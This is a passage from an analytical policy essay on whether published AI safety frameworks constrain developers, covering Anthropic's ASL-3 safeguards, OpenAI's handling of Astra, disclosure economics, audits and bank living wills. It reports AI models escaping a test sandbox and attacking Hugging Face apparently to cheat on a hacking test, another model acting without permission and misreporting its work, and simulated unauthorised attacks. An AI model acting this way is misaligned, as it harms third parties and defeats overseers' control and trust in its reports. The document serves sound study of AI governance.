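A company could still satisfy most of these tests on paper. Alyeska's plan included a deadline and a barge, but only an inspection could have shown that the barge wasn't ready. An AI company that says it can withdraw a dangerous model within an hour could hold a drill without warning its staff, let an outsider time it, and publish the result.

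## Whether published safety frameworks have constrained developers

One of the main arguments for publishing a safety plan is that a developer will behave better if the public can read the plan than if it stays in an internal file. An outsider who timed a company's drill for withdrawing a model would learn whether the company can do it quickly, but not why it had prepared to. The company might have prepared without publishing anything, since a dangerous model left online would also drive away customers.

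No developer has published a complete plan, so nobody can test this argument directly. But developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, and a few have since had to make expensive decisions that their frameworks covered.

### How publication could change what a developer does

A published framework could affect a developer's conduct in several ways:

- Managers who have announced a safety goal want to avoid the embarrassment of missing it.
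- Staff in different teams know that the goal is official, so they find it easier to get each other's help.
- Critics can compare what the company does with what it wrote, and complain.
- Rivals can copy the framework.
- Legislators can require every developer to do what some have already promised.

A developer may also install a safeguard for reasons other than publication, such as customer demand, internal policy or a legal requirement. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of installing a certain safeguard for commercial reasons alone. The chance rises to 60% if its managers adopt an internal policy, to 70% if they publish the policy, and to 90% if a law then makes the safeguard compulsory. Publication adds only ten percentage points, plus some of the law's twenty if legislators copied the policy.

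Nobody knows how often published frameworks have constrained developers, but the details of a decision give some clues about the reasons for it. Commercial motives probably don't explain a safeguard that annoys customers, and legal duty doesn't explain one that a company installed before any law applied.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

The best evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct is Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The safeguards cover models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, and they include strong protection against jailbreaks on those subjects. Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous material.

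In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP pressured them to stop jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very much like the RSP.

Once the classifiers were invented, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them whenever those systems changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved an exemption, and make sure the companies reselling access to Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the RSP, some of them would have made jailbreaks a priority and others wouldn't, and that the protection would have been weak because it depended on so many things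 going right.

Commercial motives don't explain this very well. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in keeping its chatbot from helping with a massacre, but the classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block paying customers who have done nothing wrong. Legal duty doesn't explain it either, because California didn't pass SB 53 until that September.

The effect of publishing the RSP is hard to separate from the effect of adopting it. Karnofsky thinks the policy had force mostly because everyone at the company knew that a goal was public and that the leadership supported it. The leadership could have supported a private policy just as strongly, but publication probably made the goal harder to drop, because staff could expect outsiders to notice.

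Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky found that just gathering the information in one place showed the company its weaknesses. An internal report would have done that too. But staff often asked how they would explain a weaker safeguard in the next update, and they would have had less reason to ask if nobody outside the company was going to read it.

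Karnofsky isn't neutral, since he led the rewriting of the RSP and wants to show that such policies can work without a binding promise to pause. Even so, he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he calls the policy's effect on security mixed.

The RSP led Anthropic to expand its security work more aggressively and to concentrate on protecting model weights. Anthropic put particular effort into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its network, so that a thief can't quickly copy a model's enormous weight files. Karnofsky thinks these controls were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a lot of other kinds of attack. If he is right, the RSP changed what the security staff did but may not have made the company much more secure.

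The RSP also had less effect once its goals became too hard. When Anthropic began preparing for the next level, ASL-4, Karnofsky noticed that the earlier urgency had gone. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

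### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI had to apply its own framework in August 2026, in more confusing circumstances. In July, two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

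Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

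OpenAI paused the work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls and continued the rest. It also announced other restrictions over the next few weeks, partly because of Hugging Face.

| Restriction | When | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| No running of frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the attack | The attack |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Announced on 18 August | The attack, though an earlier post also mentioned Astra |
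| Hold on the largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Pause in Astra work that lacked the stricter controls | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Advanced cyber features only for a small group of testers at first | At release in September | Astra's Critical rating |

Only the last three are good evidence that the framework mattered. OpenAI would have had to respond to the attack whether or not it had a framework, but without the Critical threshold it would have had less reason to treat Astra more strictly than its other models.

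OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate tasks by mistake, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

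But OpenAI is the main source for all this, and it has an interest in crediting its own framework. It was also under a lot of pressure after the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it told reporters that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, but a company in its position would want to say that.

OpenAI later held back another model without citing a published threshold. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its limits and misreports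 its work. An internal standard might have been enough to hold back the first Astra too.

Some critics thought the Critical threshold should have applied earlier. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked several of them about the models that attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who both campaign for stricter rules, thought those models appeared to meet the definition. Johnston conceded some doubt, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. In August it said it had assessed its previous models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack.

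OpenAI also judged for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

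The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier, Mint reports. The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web, so the result doesn't show that the full safeguards were inadequate. But it suggests that a company's choice of tests can affect whether it thinks it has met its own standard.

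I think the framework probably constrained OpenAI, but only through a few weeks' delay and some continuing limits on Astra's use. It didn't make the company wait for an outsider to agree that the model was safe.

### Reports that came late or not at all

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House, among other things, to publish reports on all significant new public models. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

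Transformer notes that people disagree about whether Google broke its promise, because the text didn't clearly require the report to come out with the model. Both companies interpreted the promise in a way that let them release on the day they wanted. Google regarded the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

The promise may still have had some effect, since Google did publish a report and might otherwise have published it later or never. Critics also knew what to ask for, which makes this the clearest example of outside criticism at work, although nobody outside Google knows whether the criticism made it publish sooner. Google could also have published the report out of habit, as it had published similar ones for some earlier models. Criticism didn't lead OpenAI to publish a system card for GPT-4.1.

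Neither case shows that the company skipped safety testing. A late report matters mainly because outsiders can't respond to a problem they haven't heard about, and OpenAI and Google were warning around that time that their models might soon be dangerous. Transformer's article favours more transparency. It discloses that its author's partner works at Google DeepMind and that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work.

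Anthropic's promise to pause is harder to judge, because the company withdrew it in February 2026, before it had to either pause or break the promise. Karnofsky wrote at the time that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI paused some training that summer, for two weeks in some cases and longer for its largest planned run, but only after its models had attacked another company. This is weak evidence against him, because it suggests only that a company will slow down after a frightening incident, and the original promise required more than that.

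In Transformer's 2025 article, Ajeya Cotra worried that if AI became very risky within a few years, companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit", because they wouldn't have time to prepare adequate safeguards. Anthropic's withdrawal fits this prediction fairly well, but OpenAI's handling of Astra fits it less well because OpenAI built extra safeguards before the release.

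### Scoring companies against their promises

Individual cases can mislead, because people remember dramatic failures and companies advertise their successes. A few researchers have tried to check promises more systematically.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of AI companies' promises to the White House. It covers all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 smaller ones and gave each company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had kept. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

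The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had less time to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The results varied much more from promise to promise:

| What the companies promised | Result |
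|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 companies |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 companies |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% average score |
| Protect model weights | 17% average score |
| Share information on risks with the government | 2 companies |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 companies |

Every company reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues point out that the market clearly rewards such reports, because they are also advertising. The companies did much worse at keeping promises that don't help sales, which is roughly what one would expect if they mostly did what they would have done anyway.

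The low score for protecting weights is less damning than it looks. The companies had promised to protect the weights, not to publish how, and they had good security reasons for saying little. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, but some of them may have had decent security that nobody could see. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% is the figure that fits the individual scores.)

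Wang and colleagues also scored some items generously. For example, they gave companies that didn't make audio or images full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

The study can't be used to determine whether the promises changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with similar companies that didn't sign. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The extra two months can't explain much of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways that fitted the promises. If so, the gap would reflect which companies chose to sign early rather than an effect of signing.

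Publication dates give better evidence about the effect of the promises made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably had an effect. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks, from about three-fifths of the signatories.

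Writing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise. A count of published documents can't show whether companies follow them, and the *AI Safety Index* mostly grades how good the policies and practices are. Wang and colleagues recommended requiring companies to report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether it changed their behavior. Researchers could then say much more about cause and effect.

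### Copying and conversion into law

Rivals and legislators can copy a framework only if it is published. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published its RSP, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI says in the footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for which risks to track. OpenAI could have had similar ideas on its own, but it is unusual for a company to credit two competitors.

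Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since based rules on these frameworks. Karnofsky, who had hoped for this from the start, says that much of the content of the most promising laws is a requirement to have such a framework. But he says no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The laws mostly require companies to have a framework and let each company decide what goes in it.

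The first public accusation under California's law concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High level for cyberattacks, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its developer or working against it) for models at that level that the company uses internally on a large scale. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

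OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its own wording ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it.

The dispute comes from a table in the framework. One column describes the risk that a High model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column lists the required safeguards without mentioning autonomy. The Midas Project is right on a plain reading of the safeguards column, but OpenAI's reading has some support from another table, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy.

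Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it was less careful about autonomy than about hacking. It gave the model a High rating because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking skills. For autonomy, it relied on indirect tests and its own experts to conclude that the model lacked the ability, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Yet OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

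California's attorney general wouldn't say whether he was investigating, and no public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. The Midas Project could make the complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. But there is no sign that the complaint made OpenAI add the missing safeguards in February.

The attack on Hugging Face made the argument look less technical. The models involved reportedly acted alone for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI said in August that it hadn't been monitoring every training run and test in which its models used tools, and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the attack. So the company seems to have had safeguards that would probably have worked but not used them where its models were most dangerous. Nobody has shown that following the Midas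 Project's reading in February would have fixed this.

The Midas Project made a further accusation in September. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with California's law, much as Anthropic had done. OpenAI promised in that framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

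Publishing a risk tier would be much easier for OpenAI than accepting the restrictions it accepted for Astra. If the accusation is right, OpenAI took the demanding measures in its voluntary Preparedness Framework more seriously than the paperwork in its legal framework. That would be some evidence for internal adoption, because OpenAI's staff had worked with the Preparedness Framework since 2023 and had written the legal framework to satisfy regulators.

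On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

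## How to judge a safety plan that outsiders cannot read

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against a published framework. If a developer says it has a safety plan but can't share it, outsiders have only the developer's word.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, comes close to having a safety plan that outsiders cannot read. Its founders planned to advance AI as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announces new startup to tackle safe superintelligence*. A year later Sutskever told staff and investors that "we know what to do", a line The Decoder used as a headline.

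In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever what SSI's plan was for making very powerful AI go well. Sutskever answered in general terms. He said he had come to think gradual release was more important, because people find it hard to imagine AI systems that don't exist yet, and that this might change the company's plans. Earlier in the interview he had declined to explain his ideas about why people learn more reliably than AI models, saying that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail".

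An official or a job applicant who heard Sutskever's statement that "we know what to do" couldn't tell whether he meant a safety method, a way of building AI, or just that he felt confident. He didn't claim to have a secret safety plan. In an earlier interview on radio station WHBL's website, he had said that the most important safety work would come after a breakthrough that changed everything people know about AI, so SSI may not have a complete plan to share yet.

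### Why the claim alone means little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that how much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

Suppose a developer knows how good its safety plan is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator decides how much freedom to give the developer, on the same scale. The regulator wants to grant freedom equal to the plan's quality, so it would grant 0.5 for a plan of quality 0.5. The developer always wants 0.1 more than that. If the regulator believed any number the developer reported, a developer with a plan of quality 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator knows this, so it can't trust exact numbers.

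The developer can still convey something by speaking in rough categories. With these numbers, Crawford and Sobel's model allows two. The developer says "poor" if its plan is below 0.3 and "good" if it is above. The regulator then assumes the middle of the range, so it grants 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". A developer with a plan of 0.2 wants freedom of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. (The model assumes that a developer doesn't want far more freedom than its plan deserves, perhaps because it would get the blame for an accident.)

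If the developer wants at least 0.25 more freedom than its plan warrants, even these two categories stop working, and the regulator should ignore whatever the developer says. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Cheap Talk* covers the two extremes. A speaker can reveal everything when both sides want exactly the same thing, but listeners learn nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss.

AI developers don't want a catastrophe, but they get most of the profit from taking a risk and would suffer only part of the harm. Outsiders should therefore believe a developer that admits its safeguards don't work more readily than one that says it has a good plan. A developer loses customers by admitting this, so it has little reason to make it up. But every developer would like people to think it has a good plan, whether or not it does.

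Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of situations. At one end is cheap talk, where the speaker faces no penalty for lying. At the other, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk moves developers slightly away from cheap talk, but a prosecutor would struggle to disprove a claim as vague as "we have a plan."

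### What outsiders can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the case in which the speaker can't lie. Suppose the quality of developers' plans is spread evenly from 0 to 1, publishing is free, and readers can check the quality of a published plan. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each plan is average, or 0.5, so every developer with a better plan gains by publishing it. Outsiders then assume that the remaining plans average 0.25, so the developers above 0.25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst plan has nothing to gain by publishing.

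If AI worked like this, outsiders could conclude that every unpublished plan was terrible. But publishing a plan has the drawbacks already described, such as letting rivals copy from it. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling partway.

Suppose publishing costs a developer 0.2 on the same scale. A developer with a plan of quality *t* gets *t* − 0.2 if it publishes. If all the plans below *t* stay hidden, outsiders assume that a hidden plan is worth the average of that group, which is *t*/2. The developer at the threshold does equally well either way:

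*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2, so *t* = 0.4.

Developers with plans below 0.4 stay silent, and outsiders rate each of those plans at 0.2. A plan of 0.39 is therefore underrated by 0.19, but its developer still stays silent because publishing would cost 0.2. The threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody publishes, however good their plan is.

A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this in 1985 for company managers, who may or may not have received news about their firm. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding bad news, so a manager with bad news can pass as uninformed.

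To apply this to AI, suppose half of all developers have no plan because it is too early to write one, and outsiders would rate them at 0.5 if they knew this. The table combines these assumptions with the costs above.

| Situation | Plans that stay hidden | Share of developers that are silent | How outsiders rate a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a plan, publishing is free | Almost none | Almost none | 0 |
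| Everyone has a plan, publishing costs 0.2 | Below 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Half have no plan, publishing is free | Below 0.41 | 71% | 0.41 |
| Half have no plan, publishing costs 0.2 | Below 0.63 | 81% | 0.43 |
| Everyone has a plan, publishing costs 0.5 or more | All | 100% | 0.5 |

If half of developers had no plan and the cost of publishing were fairly low, four in five would publish nothing. Outsiders would rate the silent ones only slightly below average, so a developer with a bad plan could easily hide among them.

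This depends on how outsiders treat a developer with no plan. In Dye's model, uninformed managers have done nothing wrong, so investors treat their firms as average. If outsiders instead rated having no plan at 0, and publishing were free, any developer with a plan would gain by publishing it, and only those without one would stay silent. The argument that plans are premature therefore helps a developer whose plan is poor, even if that developer never makes the argument.

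Some observers suspected that developers were silent because they had nothing to disclose. In 2022, after OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, Rob Bensinger of MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too, with the sensitive parts "fuzzed out". He reported Eliezer Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had a secret plan, good or bad. One commenter replied that he would be very surprised if the two companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no clearly written document or disagreed internally.

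### When developers disclose anyway

A developer knows far more than outsiders do about how much a rival could copy, but in Verrecchia's model everyone knows the cost of disclosure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, let the cost vary from firm to firm and assume that only the firm knows its own. Their model includes Verrecchia's as the case in which all firms have the same cost, and Dye's as the case in which the cost is either zero or infinite.

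Disclosure harms some firms more than others, which helps explain why companies sometimes publish bad news. If it harmed every firm equally, only those with good enough news would publish. Bertomeu and colleagues tested this idea on managers' forecasts of their own firms' earnings. Many of the forecasts were disappointing, which fits the explanation. So when Anthropic admits to a failure that a competitor keeps quiet about, Anthropic's safety work isn't necessarily worse, because Anthropic may just have less to lose by admitting it.

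They also point out that a cost of disclosure doesn't always stop unravelling, though Verrecchia is commonly misread as saying it does. If some hidden results are disastrous, outsiders will rate every silent firm so low that a firm with a poor result would rather accept the cost and publish. This could apply to plans for superintelligence, the worst of which might be catastrophic.

But it only works if outsiders assume the worst and act on that assumption. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information, so those who withheld it benefited. AI customers are probably no more suspicious, since most choose a chatbot for what it can do.

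### How far a claim or an audit should change the odds

Outsiders can compare a developer's claim with an auditor's opinion using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose outsiders start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a developer has a good plan. Of the developers with a good plan, 60% say they have a secret one. So do 50% of those without a good plan, because saying so is free. The chance that a developer making the claim has a good plan is

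(30% × 60%) ÷ (30% × 60% + 70% × 50%) = 18% ÷ 53% = 34%.

The claim has raised the estimate by four percentage points. Hearing it again doesn't raise the estimate further, because a developer willing to make the claim once will make it again.

Now suppose an auditor reads the plan in confidence and announces only whether it is good. The auditor confirms 80% of good plans and wrongly confirms 10% of bad ones. After a confirmation, the chance that the plan is good is

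(30% × 80%) ÷ (30% × 80% + 70% × 10%) = 24% ÷ 31% = 77%.

The audit is much better evidence than the developer's own claim that its plan is good. The auditor is eight times as likely to confirm a good plan as a bad one, but developers with good plans are only 1.2 times as likely as those with bad plans to claim theirs is good. If the auditor declines to confirm the plan, the estimated probability that it is good falls to 9%.

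These results depend heavily on how often the auditor approves a bad plan. If an auditor approved half of the bad plans because it wanted to keep the developer as a client, its approval would raise the estimate only to 41%. A developer could get a similar result from strict auditors by hiring up to five, one after another, and announcing only a favourable answer. In that case, 41% of bad plans would pass, and a confirmation would raise the estimate only to 51%. Outsiders therefore need to know who chose the auditor and whether other auditors had already rejected the plan. An auditor also needs enough access to judge the plan, which is hard to arrange in practice.

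### Signals that cost something

Outsiders can also look at what a developer does. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will pay a price for backing down. The price can be political, reputational or financial. CSET describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
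- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example to build a testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time, as when a developer agrees to let others keep checking its systems.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start but can be earned back, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to understand.

A signal of a good safety plan is informative only if it costs more for developers without one, but it doesn't have to be expensive. Suppose that being trusted is worth $100 million. A $60 million donation to safety research costs every developer the same, so one without a good plan would also make it. An outside review costs $20 million in staff time, but a developer without a good plan would lose another $200 million when the reviewers reported the problem. Only developers with a good plan would agree to the review, even though it costs them less than the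 donation.

By this standard, outside access is the most informative signal that developers currently send. For example, it led to the UK AI Security Institute's worrying results on Astra, which OpenAI would be unlikely to have chosen to publicize. The signal is weaker if the developer controls what evaluators can publish. After spending months on a public assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, Cotra complained that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

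Delayed releases come next, because they cost a lot. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), argued that developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay costs them money. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up some of that income by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. It also published a 244-page system card for the model, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes.

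But a company can delay a model for several reasons. The model may be unreliable or too expensive to run, and calling it dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sets out the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release another model, Fable, if Mythos was so dangerous, though the article itself finds the company's actions understandable. A delay also shows that a developer is worried about one model, but the developer may have no idea what to do about the next one.

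Delays may become less informative as more companies restrict their models. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) gives Mythos and GPT-Rosalind as examples. Restricting a model stood out when only one company did it, but if customers and officials come to expect restrictions, a company with no safety plan will impose them too.

Promises that courts can enforce could be the best signal of a developer's intentions, because a developer that expects to break them has the most to lose by making them. At the moment they are fairly weak, because SB 53's penalties are too small to deter a leading developer, which can also keep its promises vague. If California wins the court-ordered changes it wants from OpenAI, those will be harder to ignore, but they won't reveal OpenAI's intentions because it will have been forced to accept them.

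Money spent on safety is the least informative of the four. Outsiders usually can't check it, and much of it also improves the product. A promise to spend is even weaker evidence. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. A budget would be better evidence if it showed what each sum was for and an accountant had checked it.

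### What the models leave out

In the examples above, every plan has a quality between 0 and 1 that a reader can check, but there is no agreed way to measure the quality of a real safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper Google DeepMind published in April 2025, proposes two lines of defense. One is to train the model to have the right aims, partly by using AI to help people check its work. The other is to monitor the model and limit its access, so that it can do less harm if the training fails.

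In *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), the Future of Life Institute lists the paper among the company's research efforts but says it found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control. The institute also looks for a company's own numerical estimate of its chance of success. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, describes a different aim in the interview transcribed in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*. He says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and isn't trying to foresee every problem.

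Two honest auditors could disagree about a secret plan because they judge it by different standards. In the same way, a reader who wants a guide to the next few years might give the paper 0.7, while one who wants a plan for superintelligence might give it 0.2. An auditor should therefore say what standard the plan met. For example, "the plan covers every threat that the company's own tests have found" is more useful than "the plan is good".

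Readers also can't check whether a developer will follow its plan, so publishing one reveals less than the unravelling argument assumes. One commenter on Zvi's *On Google's Safety Plan* dismisses such documents as "nice-sounding non-binding PR", because he expects companies to ignore or amend them when they get in the way. That goes too far, since Anthropic's framework did lead it to install some expensive safeguards.

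The models also have a single audience, while a developer has many. A plan to stop training at a certain level might please regulators but alarm investors, so a developer that stays silent could still have a plan that regulators would welcome. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional.

Audiences can also disagree about what a signal means. When Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown while preparing to sell shares, some people took it as a warning and others as a way to raise the company's value, according to an analysis from Fudan University. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning depends on its role in the system, including what the system rewards companies for doing. Companies will express worry if investors pay more for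 shares in companies that do.

The hardest problem is that a developer may be wrong about its own plan. A developer can show that it believes in its plan by making sacrifices for it, but a sincere developer with a bad plan will make the same sacrifices as one with a good plan. SSI has given up income from selling products while it concentrates on research. That suggests Sutskever is sincere when he says he knows what to do, but he could still be mistaken. The RAF showed its confidence in the Nimrod about as strongly as it could, by letting its own crews fly in it, but the aircraft was unsafe.

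Outsiders can ask for at least one auditor who doubts the developer's approach, since an auditor who shares its assumptions will probably miss the same mistakes. They can also ask the developer to commit to its predictions by publishing a cryptographic hash of the secret plan and a date for releasing the plan itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one letter. It doesn't show that the plan is good, but once the plan is released, it would reveal any later change to the predictions. If the plan said that a certain test would catch deceptive models by 2028, everyone could then check whether it had.

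## How banking, nuclear and chemical regulators divide public from confidential information

A developer can show its safety plan to some people without publishing it. American banks, nuclear plants and chemical plants already do something similar. They must write down how they could fail, and the law determines which parts the public sees and which only officials see. All three systems have failed, sometimes because officials kept too much secret and sometimes because nobody had asked the company about the danger that mattered.

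### Living wills for large banks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, panic spread through the financial system. Congress responded with section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010), which requires the largest banks to write plans for their own failure. Each plan, usually called a living will, describes how the company could go through bankruptcy quickly without seriously damaging the American economy. The bank files it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

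The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires every living will to have a public section and a confidential section. A full plan's public section names the bank's main subsidiaries, businesses and officers, summarises its finances and describes its strategy "at a high level", including who might buy its parts. The confidential section contains much more detail. For example, the bank has to report any weaknesses in the computer systems that would supply data in a crisis, and say when it will fix them.

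The bank can ask for confidential treatment, but exemptions in freedom of information law determine what the regulators may withhold. The rule also addresses two legal concerns about candid documents. Filing a plan doesn't waive any legal privilege that covers its contents, and the rule creates no new right to sue over a plan.

Regulators can reject a bank's living will. They have 12 months to respond. If they jointly find that it isn't credible, the bank normally has 90 days to submit a better one. If that one isn't credible either, they can make the bank hold more capital or stop it from growing. After two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business.

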